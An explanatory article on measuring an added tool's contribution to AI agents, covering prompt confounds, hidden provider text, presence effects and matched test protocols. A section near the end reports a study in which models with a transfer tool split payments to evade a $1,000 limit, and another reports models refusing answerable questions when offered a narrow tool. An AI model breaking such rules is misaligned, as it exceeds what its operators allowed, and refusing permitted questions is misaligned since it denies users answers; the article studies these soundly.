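# Testing what an added tool contributes to an AI agent when the task instructions are held fixed

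## What is being compared when an agent is given a new tool?

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task by repeatedly using tools, such as a search engine, a code interpreter or a database, and reading the results before it answers. The usual way to test whether a tool helps is to run the agent on the same tasks with and without it and subtract one score from the other. Taking a tool away from a working agent is called ablation, which *What Does Tool Ablation Measure?* (Khoeurn, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes as the standard way to find out which tools matter. But adding a tool usually means changing other things as well, so the difference in score also includes the effect of those changes.

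### What the model reads

A language model turns text into more text. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues, 2026) points out in its definitions that a model retains nothing from one call to the next and cannot act by itself. The software around the model, called the harness, supplies the memory and carries out the actions. At each step the harness builds a prompt, sends it to the model and inspects the output. If the output is a request to use a tool (a tool call), the harness runs the tool, appends the result to the conversation and sends the whole conversation back to the model. The loop ends when the model gives its answer or reaches the limit on time or steps. An agent is therefore a model plus a harness, and any score for an agent is a score for the two together, as Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, states explicitly in its guide *Demystifying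 evals for AI agents*.

The text given to the model has several parts. The task prompt states the task and is usually the user's message. The system prompt comes before it and holds standing instructions, such as the agent's role and its rules for using tools. A tool enters the prompt as a tool definition, which gives the tool's name, a plain-language description of what it does and when to use it, and a specification of the arguments it takes. The prompt does not include the tool's code, so before the first call the model's only information about the tool comes from the definition and any instructions about it.

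Here is an invented request to an agent that answers questions from warehouse staff, shown first without a calculator tool and then with one. Its parts follow the order of the template in Anthropic's *Define tools*.

| Part of the request | Without the tool | With the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Text the model's provider adds | none | You can call the tools listed below. Write each call in this format: (format rules follow) |
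| Tool definition | none | Name: calculator. Description: evaluates an arithmetic expression and returns the result. Argument: expression (text). |
| System prompt | You answer questions from warehouse staff. | You answer questions from warehouse staff. Break each problem into steps. Use the calculator for arithmetic. Check that the result is plausible, and put the final number on its own line. |
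| Task prompt | We shipped 1,847 crates of 36 bottles, and 212 bottles broke on the way. How many arrived whole? | We shipped 1,847 crates of 36 bottles, and 212 bottles broke on the way. How many arrived whole? |

Everything above the task prompt differs between the two columns. The task prompt is identical, so an evaluator who checks only that row will believe that the instructions are fixed. For Claude Opus 5.5, the provider's addition alone is 286 tokens (the word fragments in which a model reads text), according to Anthropic's *Tool use with Claude*, and that figure excludes the tool definition.

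Adding the calculator also changes the sequence of steps in a run. Without it, the model receives one prompt and writes one answer. With it, the model may output a call containing the expression 1847 × 36 − 212. The harness evaluates the expression and sends a second request containing the tool definition, the original prompt, the call and the result (66,280). The model then writes its reply. OpenAI's *Function calling* describes the same cycle for that company's models, repeated as often as the task requires.

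### Modes, baselines and confounds

Each column of the table is a mode, one configuration of an agent, defined by the tools and instructions it receives. The evaluator measures the gain against the baseline, the mode without the added tool. A confound is anything else that changes with the tool and could itself explain the difference in score. More broadly, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *"LLM Agent Performance" Is Not a Single Evaluation Target*, count any material difference as an uncontrolled confound unless the evaluator has declared it part of what is being compared or varied it on purpose. Jarmak (2026) writes in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* that when the prompt, the token budget or the harness version changes along with the component, the comparison measures "an unspecified bundle of changes".

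Wording is the confound developers are most likely to introduce deliberately, because model providers recommend adding instructions about tools. OpenAI advises developers to use the system prompt to describe when, and when not, to use each function. Anthropic notes that a line as short as "Use the tools to investigate before responding" makes its models call tools more often. In the warehouse request, most of the new system prompt has nothing to do with the calculator. Its instructions to break the problem into steps and check the result could help even a model with no tools.

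Adding a tool also tends to mean adding worked examples to the prompt. Khoeurn and colleagues studied an agent that turns plain-language questions into database queries, using a tool that compiles a structured request into query code. The prompt for this version was 1,320 words long, including detailed instructions and worked examples, while the prompt for a version with a simple lookup tool instead was 559. When the researchers removed the instructions and examples from both prompts, the score of the version with the compiling tool fell by 4.0 percentage points, while the lookup version stayed at 88.4%. The drop is only suggestive (p = 0.08, on 135 tasks with three runs each), but it suggests that the guidance may have been helping only the version with the compiling tool.

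Adding a tool also changes the answer format. The agent has to write its tool calls in a strict syntax, which can lower accuracy before any tool has run. Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Are Tools All We Need?*, measured this effect on school mathematics problems padded with irrelevant but related text. They gave models the prompt format of tool calling without giving them a tool. The accuracy of Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model, fell from 91.4% to 78.6%. GPT-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model of an earlier generation, lost 4.0 points, and the smaller Qwen3-4B lost only 0.6, so the size of the drop is hard to predict.

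The number of steps and tokens also changes, usually upwards. Khoeurn and colleagues' database agent made 4.0 tool calls and read about 40,900 prompt tokens per task with the translator, compared with 2.3 calls and about 18,000 tokens without it. Extra steps give an agent more chances both to catch mistakes and to make them. The numbers can also fall, so an evaluator has to count them. On some mathematics problems in *TIDE-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for reasoning with tools, access to Python reduced the number of tokens, probably because a few lines of code replaced a long written derivation.

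*The Wording Effect* (Thakur, An and colleagues, 2026) tested how much wording alone can affect a model's score. The study took 500 problems from each of three benchmarks and produced about 20 rewordings of each problem, using a second model to discard any that changed the correct answer. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, Microsoft's Phi-4 scored 93.4% with the original wording. It solved 99.2% of the problems in at least one wording, but only 38.2% in every wording. These two figures are extremes over about 20 attempts at each problem, so no single rewording would move the score that far. The models were also fairly small and had no tools, and the study changed the task text, whereas a developer adding a tool mostly edits the system prompt. Even so, the result is a reason not to assume by default that a change of wording has no effect.

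Instructions can also carry information, which has a stronger effect than phrasing. Wiedmann and colleagues had coding agents operate specialist scientific models on four tasks, and varied what the agents were told, from nothing beyond the task to a full recipe. In their main experiments, what the agents were told mattered more than the time budget or the choice among three models of 35 to 397 billion parameters. If a developer's new instructions for a tool include a recipe for the task, the recipe may account for most of any improvement.

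### Splitting the difference

A little notation makes the problem exact. Write Y(wording, tool) for the average score of a mode over all tasks and repeated runs. The wording is either old or new, and the tool is either present or absent. The naive comparison sets the new package against the old agent:

> Y(new, tool) − Y(old, no tool)

Now add and subtract the score of a mode that most comparisons leave out, the one with the new wording and no tool:

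> Y(new, tool) − Y(old, no tool) = [Y(new, tool) − Y(new, no tool)] + [Y(new, no tool) − Y(old, no tool)]

The first bracket is the tool effect under the new wording. The second is the wording effect without the tool.

Suppose the warehouse agent faces 200 questions, with these invented results:

| Mode | Correct answers | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Old wording, no calculator | 120 | 60% |
| New wording, no calculator | 134 | 67% |
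| New wording, calculator | 140 | 70% |

A team that ran only the first and last modes would report that the calculator adds 10 points. The middle row shows that 7 of those points come from the wording (67 − 60) and 3 from the calculator (70 − 67). The team could have gained the 7 points without connecting the calculator, by telling the model to work in steps and check itself.

The equation holds for any three numbers, but its interpretation depends on running the middle mode with the same model, harness and budget as the others, and on deciding what counts as wording. The sentence "Use the calculator for arithmetic" makes no sense to an agent without a calculator, so it has to be removed along with the tool, and its effect counts as part of the tool's contribution. The same applies to the tool's definition and any text the provider adds for it. In a matched comparison, the modes differ only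 in the tool and the text it requires. The calculator adds 3 points under the new wording, but it might add more or less under the old wording. Statisticians call such a difference an interaction, and detecting it would require a fourth mode, Y(old, tool).

The same adding and subtracting works with more than one intermediate mode. Zhang and colleagues went from plain written reasoning to a full agent with a calculator in three steps. They first added the tool-calling format with no tool, then a tool the model could call but which did no work, and then the real calculator. GPT-4.1-mini scored 90.72% with plain reasoning, then 86.76%, 48.84% and 76.60% after the three steps. The format therefore changed the score by −3.96 points, the calling procedure by −37.92 and the calculator's actual results by +27.76. The overall change of −14.12 points is a poor summary of the calculator's effect because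 it combines all three. Some of the loss attributed to the calling procedure may be due to the useless replies themselves, which could mislead a model in a way that a working tool would not.

### Tool effect and package effect

Evaluators who disagree about how much a tool helps are often measuring different things. Some measure what the tool adds when all else is equal, while others measure what the whole new package (tool, instructions, examples, format and extra steps) adds in use. For the warehouse agent, the tool adds 3 points and the package adds 10. Both numbers are correct, but it is a mistake to report the 10 points as the effect of the tool alone.

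Zhu and colleagues similarly distinguish comparing models from comparing complete agents, using an analogy from motor racing. A test bench compares engines under prescribed loads, while a Formula 1 lap time reflects the car, the driver, the tires and the strategy. Lap times are valid measurements, but a faster lap does not prove that the engine is better.

A developer choosing tools needs the package effect if the only options are the old agent and the new one, but there are usually others. The warehouse team could keep the new instructions and drop the calculator, so the calculator is worth including only if its 3-point gain justifies its cost and delay. Jarmak asks that each component of an elaborate system contribute something with the rest of the experiment held fixed, and that the full configuration beat simple alternatives at an acceptable cost.

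The database agent shows that a developer who looks only at the package can miss large effects that offset each other. Khoeurn and colleagues accept that plain removal is the right experiment for someone deciding whether to delete a tool without replacing it. On 197 tasks using Google's BigQuery database service, deleting the translator lowered Gemini 3.1 Pro's score from 64.8% to 58.2%, a 6.6-point difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.07). But the translator had also been the agent's only direct view of table and column names. When the researchers replaced it with a lookup that returned the same names and compiled nothing, the score rose to 83.1%. The 6.6 points were the sum of a 24.9-point gain from seeing the names and an 18.3-point loss from having to get them through the translator.

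Someone estimating the most a model can do needs to test the best possible package. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models for dangerous capabilities, calls this work elicitation. The institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* lists careful prompts, tools such as a command line, and agent harnesses among its techniques, and cites research in which such techniques improved performance by as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute would. The aim is to avoid underestimating the model, so it hardly matters whether the prompt or the tool unlocked an ability. The difference matters when someone proposes to reduce the risk by withholding the tool. If the split is like the warehouse agent's, removing the tool leaves 7 of the 10 points in place.

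Readers of benchmark tables are in the worst position to isolate what tools contribute. Developers often publish scores with and without tools side by side. Unless they also publish the prompts, answer formats and budgets behind both scores, the difference is at best the effect of a package of changes that readers can't identify, though readers naturally attribute it to the tools alone.

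## How does an added tool change the prompt when the task text stays the same?

An added tool can put thousands of new tokens in the model's input even when the task prompt stays the same. Some of that text comes from the evaluator and some from the harness. The model's provider inserts the rest after receiving the request, so the evaluator's log of the request won't contain that part.

### Definitions and the provider's additions

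The model receives an added tool as text, although the tool looks like a setting in the evaluator's code because developers usually pass tools in a separate field from the messages. OpenAI explains in its function-calling guide that it inserts function definitions into the system message, in a syntax its models were trained on, and charges for them as input tokens.

OpenAI (2025) documents the prompt format for gpt-oss, its family of open-weight models, because people who run those models on their own machines may have to build the prompts. Without tools, the prompt opens with a system message giving the model's identity, the date, the level of reasoning effort and the channels the model may write to, such as one for reasoning and one for the final answer. A developer message with the developer's instructions comes next. If the developer defines a function, the system message gains a line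 specifying which channel tool calls must go to, and the developer message gains a section headed "Tools", where each function appears as a line of code with its description in a comment above it.

Built-in tools can also add rules about the answer. The gpt-oss browser definition specifies a citation format and forbids quoting more than ten words directly from a page. The definition belongs in the system message, which these models prioritize over the developer's instructions and the user's request. If a task asks for the exact wording of a statute, adding the browser lets the agent find the statute but also adds a higher-priority rule against quoting it at length.

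With Claude models, adding a tool also moves the developer's instructions. Anthropic's template keeps their wording but places them after the provider's text and the tool definitions, and before the tool configuration. Position can matter a good deal, at least for small models. *Prompt Sensitivity in Tool-Augmented Model Comparisons* (2026) reports that moving a tool description into the system message shifted the highest call rate under any wording by 24 to 51 percentage points for each model in each subject area. With the description there, Qwen3-8B called the tool in every run on questions about molecules.

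Anthropic publishes the length of the text it adds automatically, and the published figures have changed. In mid-2025, Anthropic gave 346 tokens for Claude Opus 4 when the model decides whether to call a tool, and 313 when the developer forces a call. By late 2026, Anthropic's *Pricing* listed 313 and 315, respectively, for the same model. Either the hidden text or the way of counting it had changed, and an evaluator's code would not have shown which.

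| Claude model | Tokens added when the model decides | Tokens added when a call is forced |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4 | 313 | 315 |
| Opus 4.6 | 497 | 589 |
| Opus 4.7 | 675 | 804 |
| Opus 4.8 | 290 | 410 |
| Sonnet 5 | 354 | 474 |
| Opus 5 | 286 | 406 |
| Opus 5.5 | 286 | not supported |

The increase from Opus 4.6 to Opus 4.7 comes mostly from a change in how text is split into tokens. Models from 4.7 onwards split the same text into about 30% more tokens, which alone would turn 497 tokens into roughly 646. This doesn't explain the drop to 290 in Opus 4.8, because Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 split text the same way. An evaluator who tests whether a tool helps Opus 4.8 more than it helped Opus 4.7 is therefore comparing two models that received different hidden instructions.

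These figures exclude the tool definitions, which can be much longer. On recent Claude models, the definition of a command-line tool adds 325 tokens, and the definition of a text editor adds 974. The standard set of browser tools adds about 6,600 tokens, including the automatic text. By comparison, the warehouse question from the earlier example is 18 words long.

Settings that force or forbid tool calls also affect the prompt. An evaluator might force a call to test the tool fairly. On Opus 5, this adds 120 tokens, and according to Anthropic it also makes the model skip its thinking before the call, so the comparison now includes a loss of reasoning. OpenAI describes forbidding calls as a way to imitate passing no functions. For Claude models, however, Anthropic lists the same number of added tokens whether calls are optional or forbidden, as long as the request includes a tool, so forbidding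 a tool produces a different prompt from leaving it out.

### What the developer and the harness add

The usage rules that developers write into the system prompt can limit tool use as well as increase it. According to Anthropic, "Always call a tool first before responding" increases tool use more than the milder line quoted earlier, while asking the model to use its judgment keeps it low.

*Same Simulation, Different Evidence* (Zhang, Chundur and colleagues, 2026) prints its prompts in full, and they show several kinds of addition to the prompt. Its agents answered multiple-choice geochemistry questions by running PHREEQC, a program that simulates the chemistry of water. The harness passed four tool definitions through the provider's interface, and the system prompt described the same four tools again. The system prompt also listed rules, including to rely on the simulator's output rather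 than memory, and to fix the input and run it again if the result matched none of the options. Its last line named the mode in which the simulator tool was running. The user message added two sentences around each question, the second an instruction to use tools as needed for quantitative work.

The baseline runs without the simulator included none of this. They used the bare question and one of two other system prompts, which either required a single-letter answer or asked for step-by-step reasoning. The simulator's advantage over the better baseline, 15.8 to 45.6 points for five Claude and GPT models, therefore combines the effects of the tool and the different prompt. The tool probably accounts for most of the advantage here, because the wrong options typically differ from the right one only in the last printed digit, and no prompt wording will help a model guess that digit. With easier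 questions, the same design would leave the tool's contribution much less certain.

The line naming the mode gives the PHREEQC agents only a technical label ("toc", for table of contents). A label such as "baseline" or "search disabled" would give agents in one mode a hint about the experiment that agents in the other mode lack.

Harnesses also offer the model a list of tools and skills. A skill is a set of written instructions for a type of task. The harness typically shows only its name and a short description until the agent opens it. Tools can work the same way. OpenAI recommends starting with fewer than 20 functions and letting the model search for the rest, so that full definitions enter the context only when needed. In such a harness, the prompt depends partly on the model's choices, so two runs in the same mode may end up with different instructions.

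The wording of these descriptions affects which tool the model picks and whether it picks one at all. *Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs are Unreliable* (2025) tested a tool against a copy of itself whose description had an extra sentence claiming that more than 10,000 users trusted it. GPT-4.1 correctly used the edited version in 56.8% of cases and the original in 45.3%. Qwen2.5-7B used the two about equally often (38.4% and 37.8%). The effect can be large even with no competing tool. In *Prompt Sensitivity in Tool-Augmented Model Comparisons*, Phi-4 called a tool in 45%, 92% or 77% of runs on graph problems, depending on which of three descriptions it was given.

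### Task texts that mention a tool

Keeping the task prompt identical doesn't make the comparison fair if the prompt refers to the tool. An agent without a search tool can't follow the instruction "Use the search tool to find the company's revenue." It may refuse, apologize or invent a search result, and each of these lowers the baseline for reasons unrelated to whether it knew the answer. Less explicit phrases such as "look up" and "the latest figures" can have a similar effect.

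A task text can also influence tool use without mentioning tools. In *Prompt Sensitivity in Tool-Augmented Model Comparisons*, Qwen2.5-72B's tool-call rate varied by 99 percentage points across the original wordings of the graph problems. The wordings ended in different clauses about the format of the answer. When the researchers gave every wording the same final sentence, the range fell to zero. Perhaps some of the clauses read as a demand for an immediate answer. The other models responded differently to the change. Phi-4's range barely moved, from 34 to 31 points, and Qwen3-8B's rose from 10 to 21. Checking that the task text doesn't name the tool therefore doesn't rule out an interaction between the two.

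### Separating a tool's description from its output

The PHREEQC study mainly examined how a harness should deliver a long tool result, but the tool description changed along with the delivery. In the inline mode, the simulator's report came back as part of the tool result, cut to 100,000 characters if necessary. In the table-of-contents mode, the agent received an index of the report's sections and had to choose which lines to open. The model, the tools, the step limit and the 158 questions were the same in both modes. The system prompts differed only in the line describing the simulator tool and the mode name at the end.

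But the two versions of that tool line gave opposite advice about reading. The inline version advised opening files "only if you need to inspect an additional output file" or to reread part of the report. The table-of-contents version said that file contents were not included and directed the agent to the file reader. Zhang, Chundur and colleagues acknowledge that part of the difference in what the agents read may have come from these descriptions rather than from the form of the output.

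GPT-5.1 scored 11.3 points lower with the table of contents than with the inline report, and GPT-5.2 scored 7.9 points lower, though the second result is not statistically significant after correction for testing five models (p = 0.128). The scores of Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 changed by no more than a point. The logs show that the losses arose when models answered without opening the report. Given only the table of contents, the three GPT models did this in 42% to 60% of runs. They mostly used a second file, which they had asked the simulator to write and which held the same values with more digits. For one question, the correct pH in the report was 2.751. GPT-5.1 read 2.75065 in its own file, cut off the last digits and chose 2.750, a wrong option.

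To separate delivery from description, the researchers ran what they call a paired replay:

1. They took the logs of GPT-5.2's inline runs and stopped each one at its first successful simulation, before the result reached the model. This was possible for 131 of the 137 questions with numerical answers.
2. They rebuilt the agent's files and conversation as they stood at that moment.
3. They continued the run from there in two ways, once with the report inline and once with the table of contents. Both continuations had the same system prompt, history, files, file-reading tools and number of remaining turns. Neither could run the simulator again.
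4. They repeated the pair three times for each question, which gave 786 continuations.

GPT-5.2 answered 280 of 393 questions correctly (71.2%) with the report inline and 243 correctly (61.8%) with the table of contents, a difference of −9.4 points (95% interval −14.5 to −4.6). The three repeats gave similar differences (−8.4, −10.7 and −9.2). On the 84 questions where the saved report contained the right value, accuracy was 93.7% with the report inline and 83.7% with the table of contents.

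GPT-5.2 loses accuracy with the table of contents even when the system prompts are identical, so the differing descriptions can't explain all of its loss in the full runs. The replay, which covers only this model, doesn't show how much they contributed. Subtracting 7.9 from 9.4 would not give that figure, because the two numbers come from different sets of questions and the replay also fixed the simulation.

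Another experiment in the study changed a tool's description but not the tool itself. The researchers added three sentences to the table-of-contents description and repeated them in every tool result. The sentences named the report as the authoritative source and warned against answering from other files. GPT-5.2 stopped skipping the report, and its accuracy rose from 63.3% in a control run to 66.8%. Accuracy also rose from 53.8% to 61.7% for GPT-5.1 and from 73.4% to 81.6% for GPT-5.4. An instruction to round correctly, added in the same places, gave no consistent gain. With it, GPT-5.2 fell to 59.5% and GPT-5.1 rose to 56.6%. The benefit therefore came from telling the agent what to read, not from extra text or emphasis. A team that introduced the simulator and those three sentences together would have credited the simulator with the entire gain.

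### Answers that change when nobody uses the tool

In all of these cases the agents had good reason to call the tool, but an offered tool can also change the answer to a question that doesn't require it. This is a presence effect, a change in behavior caused by offering a tool, apart from any useful result it returns.

In *When Tools Get in the Way*, Paturi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026) built 500 pairs of questions in ten subjects, with one tool for each subject. The weather tool, for example, looks up current conditions. One question in each pair requires the tool, such as what the weather is in Paris now. The other is on the same subject but needs only general knowledge, such as which layer of the atmosphere contains most weather. Six models answered the general-knowledge questions first without the tool and then with it available. The questions were worded identically both times,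 and the researchers did not tell the models to use or avoid the tool.

The models gave 2,945 correct answers out of 3,000 (98.2%) without the tool, and the rate fell to 63.5% when the unnecessary tool was available. The last column of the table shows the result after the researchers added an instruction about what tools are for.

| Model | Correct without the tool (%) | Correct with the tool offered (%) | Runs that called the tool (%) | Correct with tool and instruction (%) |
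|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 99.4 | 23.4 | 7.8 | 64.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 99.6 | 59.4 | 19.4 | 93.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99.8 | 65.6 | 26.0 | 93.4 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 94.8 | 38.0 | 76.0 | 83.6 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 95.8 | 94.6 | 2.4 | 95.2 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 99.6 | 100.0 | 16.0 | 97.6 |

Unnecessary tool calls can't explain the result for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, which called the tool in only 7.8% of runs. Even if all of those runs ended in a wrong answer, the model still failed at least 68.8% of the questions without calling the tool. In one case, it correctly named the anemometer as the instrument that measures wind speed when it had no tool, but when offered a weather lookup, it replied that it could only provide weather information. Llama 3.3 70B called the tool in 76% of runs, so unnecessary calls probably account for more of its errors.

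GPT-OSS 20B and Grok 4.1 Fast were nearly unaffected, and Grok answered every question correctly even though it called the tool in 16% of runs. General ability doesn't seem to explain which models are vulnerable. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the strongest of the three Gemini models, lost about a third of its answers, while the much smaller GPT-OSS 20B lost almost none. An evaluator can't assume that a presence effect measured on one model will carry over to another.

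Paturi and colleagues think that some models treat a narrow tool as a limit on which questions they may answer. Their best evidence is the effect of adding an instruction, which they call one sentence although it has four. It tells the models that tools are optional and don't restrict their general knowledge, and that they should answer directly when the tool doesn't fit. With the instruction, the average rate of correct answers across the six models rose from 63.5% to 88.0%. If the text added with the tool had simply distracted the models or interfered with recall, adding more text should not have helped this much.

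They also report that the losses were worst where the tool's function was closest to the question, as when a tool for definite integrals was offered with questions about indefinite integrals. That pattern is less convincing. One of the general-knowledge questions on measurement asks how many meters are in a kilometer, and the tool offered with it converts units. That is a very close match, yet measurement had the highest median score of the ten subjects (91%). This question also breaks the study's rule that the tool must be unable to supply the answer.

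On the questions that did require a tool, the same four-sentence instruction lowered the tool's measured value for some models and raised it for another. GPT-OSS 20B called the tool in 72.4% of those runs, down from 94.4%, and its share of correct answers fell from 84.6% to 79.8%. Gemini 2.5 Pro's share of correct answers fell from 95.4% to 86.8%, while Llama 3.3 70B's rose from 35.0% to 87.2%.

An earlier tool call in the same conversation had mixed effects. The researchers repeated the general-knowledge questions after the model had used the tool once, appropriately, on the paired question. Models recovered 410 of the 1,056 answers they had lost when the tool was added, but lost 232 others that they had kept until then. Agents make many tool calls over long conversations, so a presence effect measured on the first message may not hold later in a run.

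Each model saw each question only once per condition, and the paper gives no confidence intervals. With 500 questions per model, chance can't explain drops of 34 to 76 points, but it could easily explain the small changes in GPT-OSS 20B and Grok. Two other limits are that some questions appear more than once and that all six models date from 2024 or 2025. Gemini 2.5 Flash, one of the three Gemini models tested, judged whether the answers were correct and may have favored its own family. But favoritism should have raised the Gemini models' scores, and all three models' scores still fell sharply.

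The study also can't determine which words caused the losses. Offering a tool adds its name, its description and any text from the provider to the prompt. An unused tool affects the model only through this text. If agents do call the tool, measuring the effect of its presence alone requires a placebo tool, which looks real but returns irrelevant content, or a no-op tool, which does nothing.

Presence effects matter for ordinary comparisons because most benchmarks mix questions that need the tool with questions that don't. Suppose a benchmark is split evenly between the two, and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite can answer none of the tool questions without the tool. It would score 49.7% without the tool, all from general knowledge. With the tool, it would answer 78.8% of the tool questions and 23.4% of the others, scoring 51.1% overall. The evaluator would report a gain of 1.4 points and conclude that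 the tool hardly matters, even though adding it let the model answer most of the tool questions and made it fail most of the others.

### Tools and rule-breaking under identical prompts

A tool can change more than accuracy. *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (Yu, Carroll and Bentley, 2026), cited by Paturi and colleagues, is a study of rule-breaking in which two open-weight models, Llama 3.1 70B and Mistral 7B, handled requests to transfer money. The rules limited each transfer to $1,000 and forbade splitting a larger sum to get around the limit. Each request ran under three conditions with the same prompts and policies: with no tools, with a transfer tool that carried out forbidden transfers, and with one that blocked them. The study included 1,500 runs in total.

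Without tools, Llama never recommended breaking the rules. With a transfer tool, it made or attempted forbidden transfers on 63% of plain requests and on 85% of requests that called the transfer an internal adjustment. With the tool, Mistral broke no rules on plain requests but broke them on 76% of the internal-adjustment requests. The paper's abstract describes both models as perfectly compliant without tools, but its results section reports that Mistral gave rule-breaking advice in up to 18% of runs, depending on the type of request.

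These figures are weaker evidence of a presence effect than they look. A model with no transfer tool can't make a forbidden transfer, so its rate of forbidden transfers is zero by design. The comparison is between what a model writes without the tool and what it does with it. This is still useful, because it shows that Llama's written refusals didn't predict how it would act on the same requests. But the rise from 0% to 85% combines any change in the model's willingness to break the rule with its new ability to break it.

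Something besides the tool also seems to have varied. Yu and colleagues set the models to give the same output for the same input, and they state that agents in the blocking and non-blocking conditions received identical observations. The first tool call should then have been the same in both conditions. But in the paper's example, the agent splits a $2,000 payment into two transfers in one condition and tries to send the full amount in the other. To find out whether a tool makes a model more willing to break a rule, an evaluator could ask the model in both conditions to state its decision before making any transfer, and score those decisions by the same standard.

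## What should be identical in both conditions, and what has to differ?

The simplest way to build a matched comparison is to write the version of the agent with the tool first. The evaluator then creates the baseline by removing the tool and any phrase that makes no sense without it. The evaluator also has to fix the settings outside the prompt before the first run, because adding a tool changes some of them by default.

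### A matched protocol

1. Write one task prompt for each task, keep the tool out of it, and freeze it. "Search for the company's revenue" becomes "What was the company's revenue?" Both modes get the same text, character for character.
2. Use the same model version, provider and sampling settings, such as temperature, which controls how random the output is. The provider matters even when the model is the same. Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *The Necessity of a Unified Framework for LLM Agentic Capabilities Evaluation*, point out that a request can fail the content filter on Microsoft's Azure service and succeed through OpenAI's own interface.
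3. Run both modes in the same harness, with the same other tools. A baseline that consists of one bare call to the model differs from an agent in its system prompt, memory and parsing as well as its tools. Parsing alone can decide a run. A strict harness counts a tool call with a stray comma as a failure, while a lenient one repairs it and carries on.
4. Keep the same output contract (the format the final answer must take) and the same scoring code, including the rule for answers the code can't read.
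5. Set equal limits on steps, tokens and time, and use the same rule in both modes for repeating a run that crashes.
6. Start every run in a fresh environment, with an empty workspace and no notes or files from earlier runs. If the agent searches the web, use a saved copy of the pages, so that both modes search the same content.
7. Add the tool definition to one mode, with a neutral sentence saying that the tool exists if the model needs one.

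The added tool should be the only deliberate difference between the two conditions, but if the baseline has no tools at all, the provider's hidden text may create another. An evaluator can prevent this by giving both conditions a tool they could use anyway, such as one for submitting the final answer. The only difference in the prompt is then the added tool's definition. Because both conditions now include the overhead of the tool-calling format, the comparison doesn't measure it. That is appropriate for an agent that already has other tools, but not for a team deciding whether to give a plain chatbot its first tool, since adding the tool would also add that overhead.

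### Wording the tool sentence

Models trained to call tools usually need no sentence beyond the tool definition. Other models, mostly older or smaller ones, need plain-text instructions saying that a tool exists and how to write a call. Here are two ways to announce the warehouse calculator:

> Biased: You are unreliable at arithmetic, so always check your working with the calculator before you answer.
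>
> Neutral: A calculator tool is available.

The biased sentence orders the model to use the calculator, which may push it to do so for sums it would have got right alone. It also asks for a check that the model could make without a calculator. A quick way to find this sort of problem is to delete any mention of the tool from the sentence and see whether an instruction remains. Here "check your working before you answer" remains, so it belongs in both conditions or in neither. The same deletion leaves no instruction in the neutral sentence.

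Some researchers use biased prompts. In *How to "train" a surgeon?*, Zhang, Han and colleagues (2026) tested models on images from operations. In the system prompt for their tool-using agents, they wrote that the model did "NOT have specialized surgical or anatomical knowledge" and instructed it to prefer tools to unsupported guessing and to plan around what it didn't know. In the prompt for the mode without tools, they only described a helpful assistant and instructed it to answer directly.

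Even a sentence that sounds more neutral than the version above, such as "You may use the calculator or ignore it," can affect behavior. When Paturi and colleagues gave models a similar reminder that tools are optional, it changed both how often the models called tools and how often they were right. The evaluator should choose the sentence before seeing any scores and report the invocation rate, which is the share of runs in which the agent calls the tool at least once. If that rate is close to zero, the comparison has measured little beyond the effect of offering the tool.

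### Equal limits and equal spending

Two modes with the same limits can still use different amounts. Suppose each warehouse run may use up to 5,000 tokens. The agent uses 400 on average without the calculator and 1,200 with it, mostly because of the second request.

To equalize spending, the evaluator could let the agent without the calculator answer each question three times and keep the most common answer. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that this raises its score from 67% to 69%, while the agent with the calculator stays at 70%. The calculator then adds 3 points at equal limits and 1 point at equal spending.

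Equal limits show what happens when an agent gets the tool and is free to work as it likes, so any extra effort the tool prompts counts towards the tool. Equal spending shows whether the tool is a better use of the money than more attempts or longer reasoning. The equal-spending figure is not a corrected version of the equal-limits figure, because the agent can't benefit from a tool's results without using tokens to read them. "Equal" also needs a unit, since two modes can match in tokens and differ in price or waiting time, especially when the tool charges a fee.

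Equal limits can still constrain one mode more than the other. The standard browser tools add 6,600 tokens to a Claude request, and these tokens count again each time the harness sends the conversation, so ten requests use 66,000 tokens for the tools alone. A limit on total tokens might stop the agent with browser tools early and never affect the baseline. The safest approach is to set limits that few runs reach and to publish the share of runs that reach them in each mode.

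Agents given the same limit can use very different numbers of steps and tokens. *UniACE* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows this in a comparison of models, rather than modes, all run in the same harness. On a set of online shopping tasks, two old models, GPT-3.5-Turbo and Llama-2-70B, had similar scores of 56.5% and 54.9%. But GPT-3.5-Turbo took 4.2 steps and read about 8,500 tokens per task, while Llama-2-70B took 21.0 steps and read about 131,800.

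The same figures show why limits should be checked against the logs. The paper gives a maximum of 20 steps per agent, yet Llama-2-70B averaged 21.0, and DeepSeek-V3.2 averaged 34.6 on customer-service tasks for a telecom company. Either the limit and the step counter define steps differently, or some runs exceeded the limit.

### Two benchmarks that keep the task prompt fixed

Some of the most careful matched comparisons so far concern skills. A skill may include scripts but is mostly text, so these studies can't separate the effect of the wording from the effect of the tool, as a calculator study can. Their controls can still be used in tool studies.

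*SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) ran 87 tasks with and without skills written by people. It used 18 configurations, each pairing a model such as GPT-5.5 or Claude Opus 4.7 with one of four harnesses. Each task ran three times in each condition, in a fresh container (an isolated copy of the same computing environment), and fixed test code marked the result. The average pass rate was 33.9% without skills and 50.5% with them, a gain of 16.6 points. Every configuration improved, by 4.1 to 25.7 points. Tasks in natural science gained most (28.8 points), and tasks in mathematics and operations research gained least (9.7).

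Contributors must write skills independently of the benchmark, from public repositories or their own past work. A skill written for a particular task could contain the solution, and the benchmark would then only measure whether the agent can copy it. The researchers also run an automatic check that rejects skills containing a task's file names, expected outputs or solution commands. Task instructions must never name a skill, so the agent has to notice that one applies, and the baseline agent is never told to open a file that doesn't exist.

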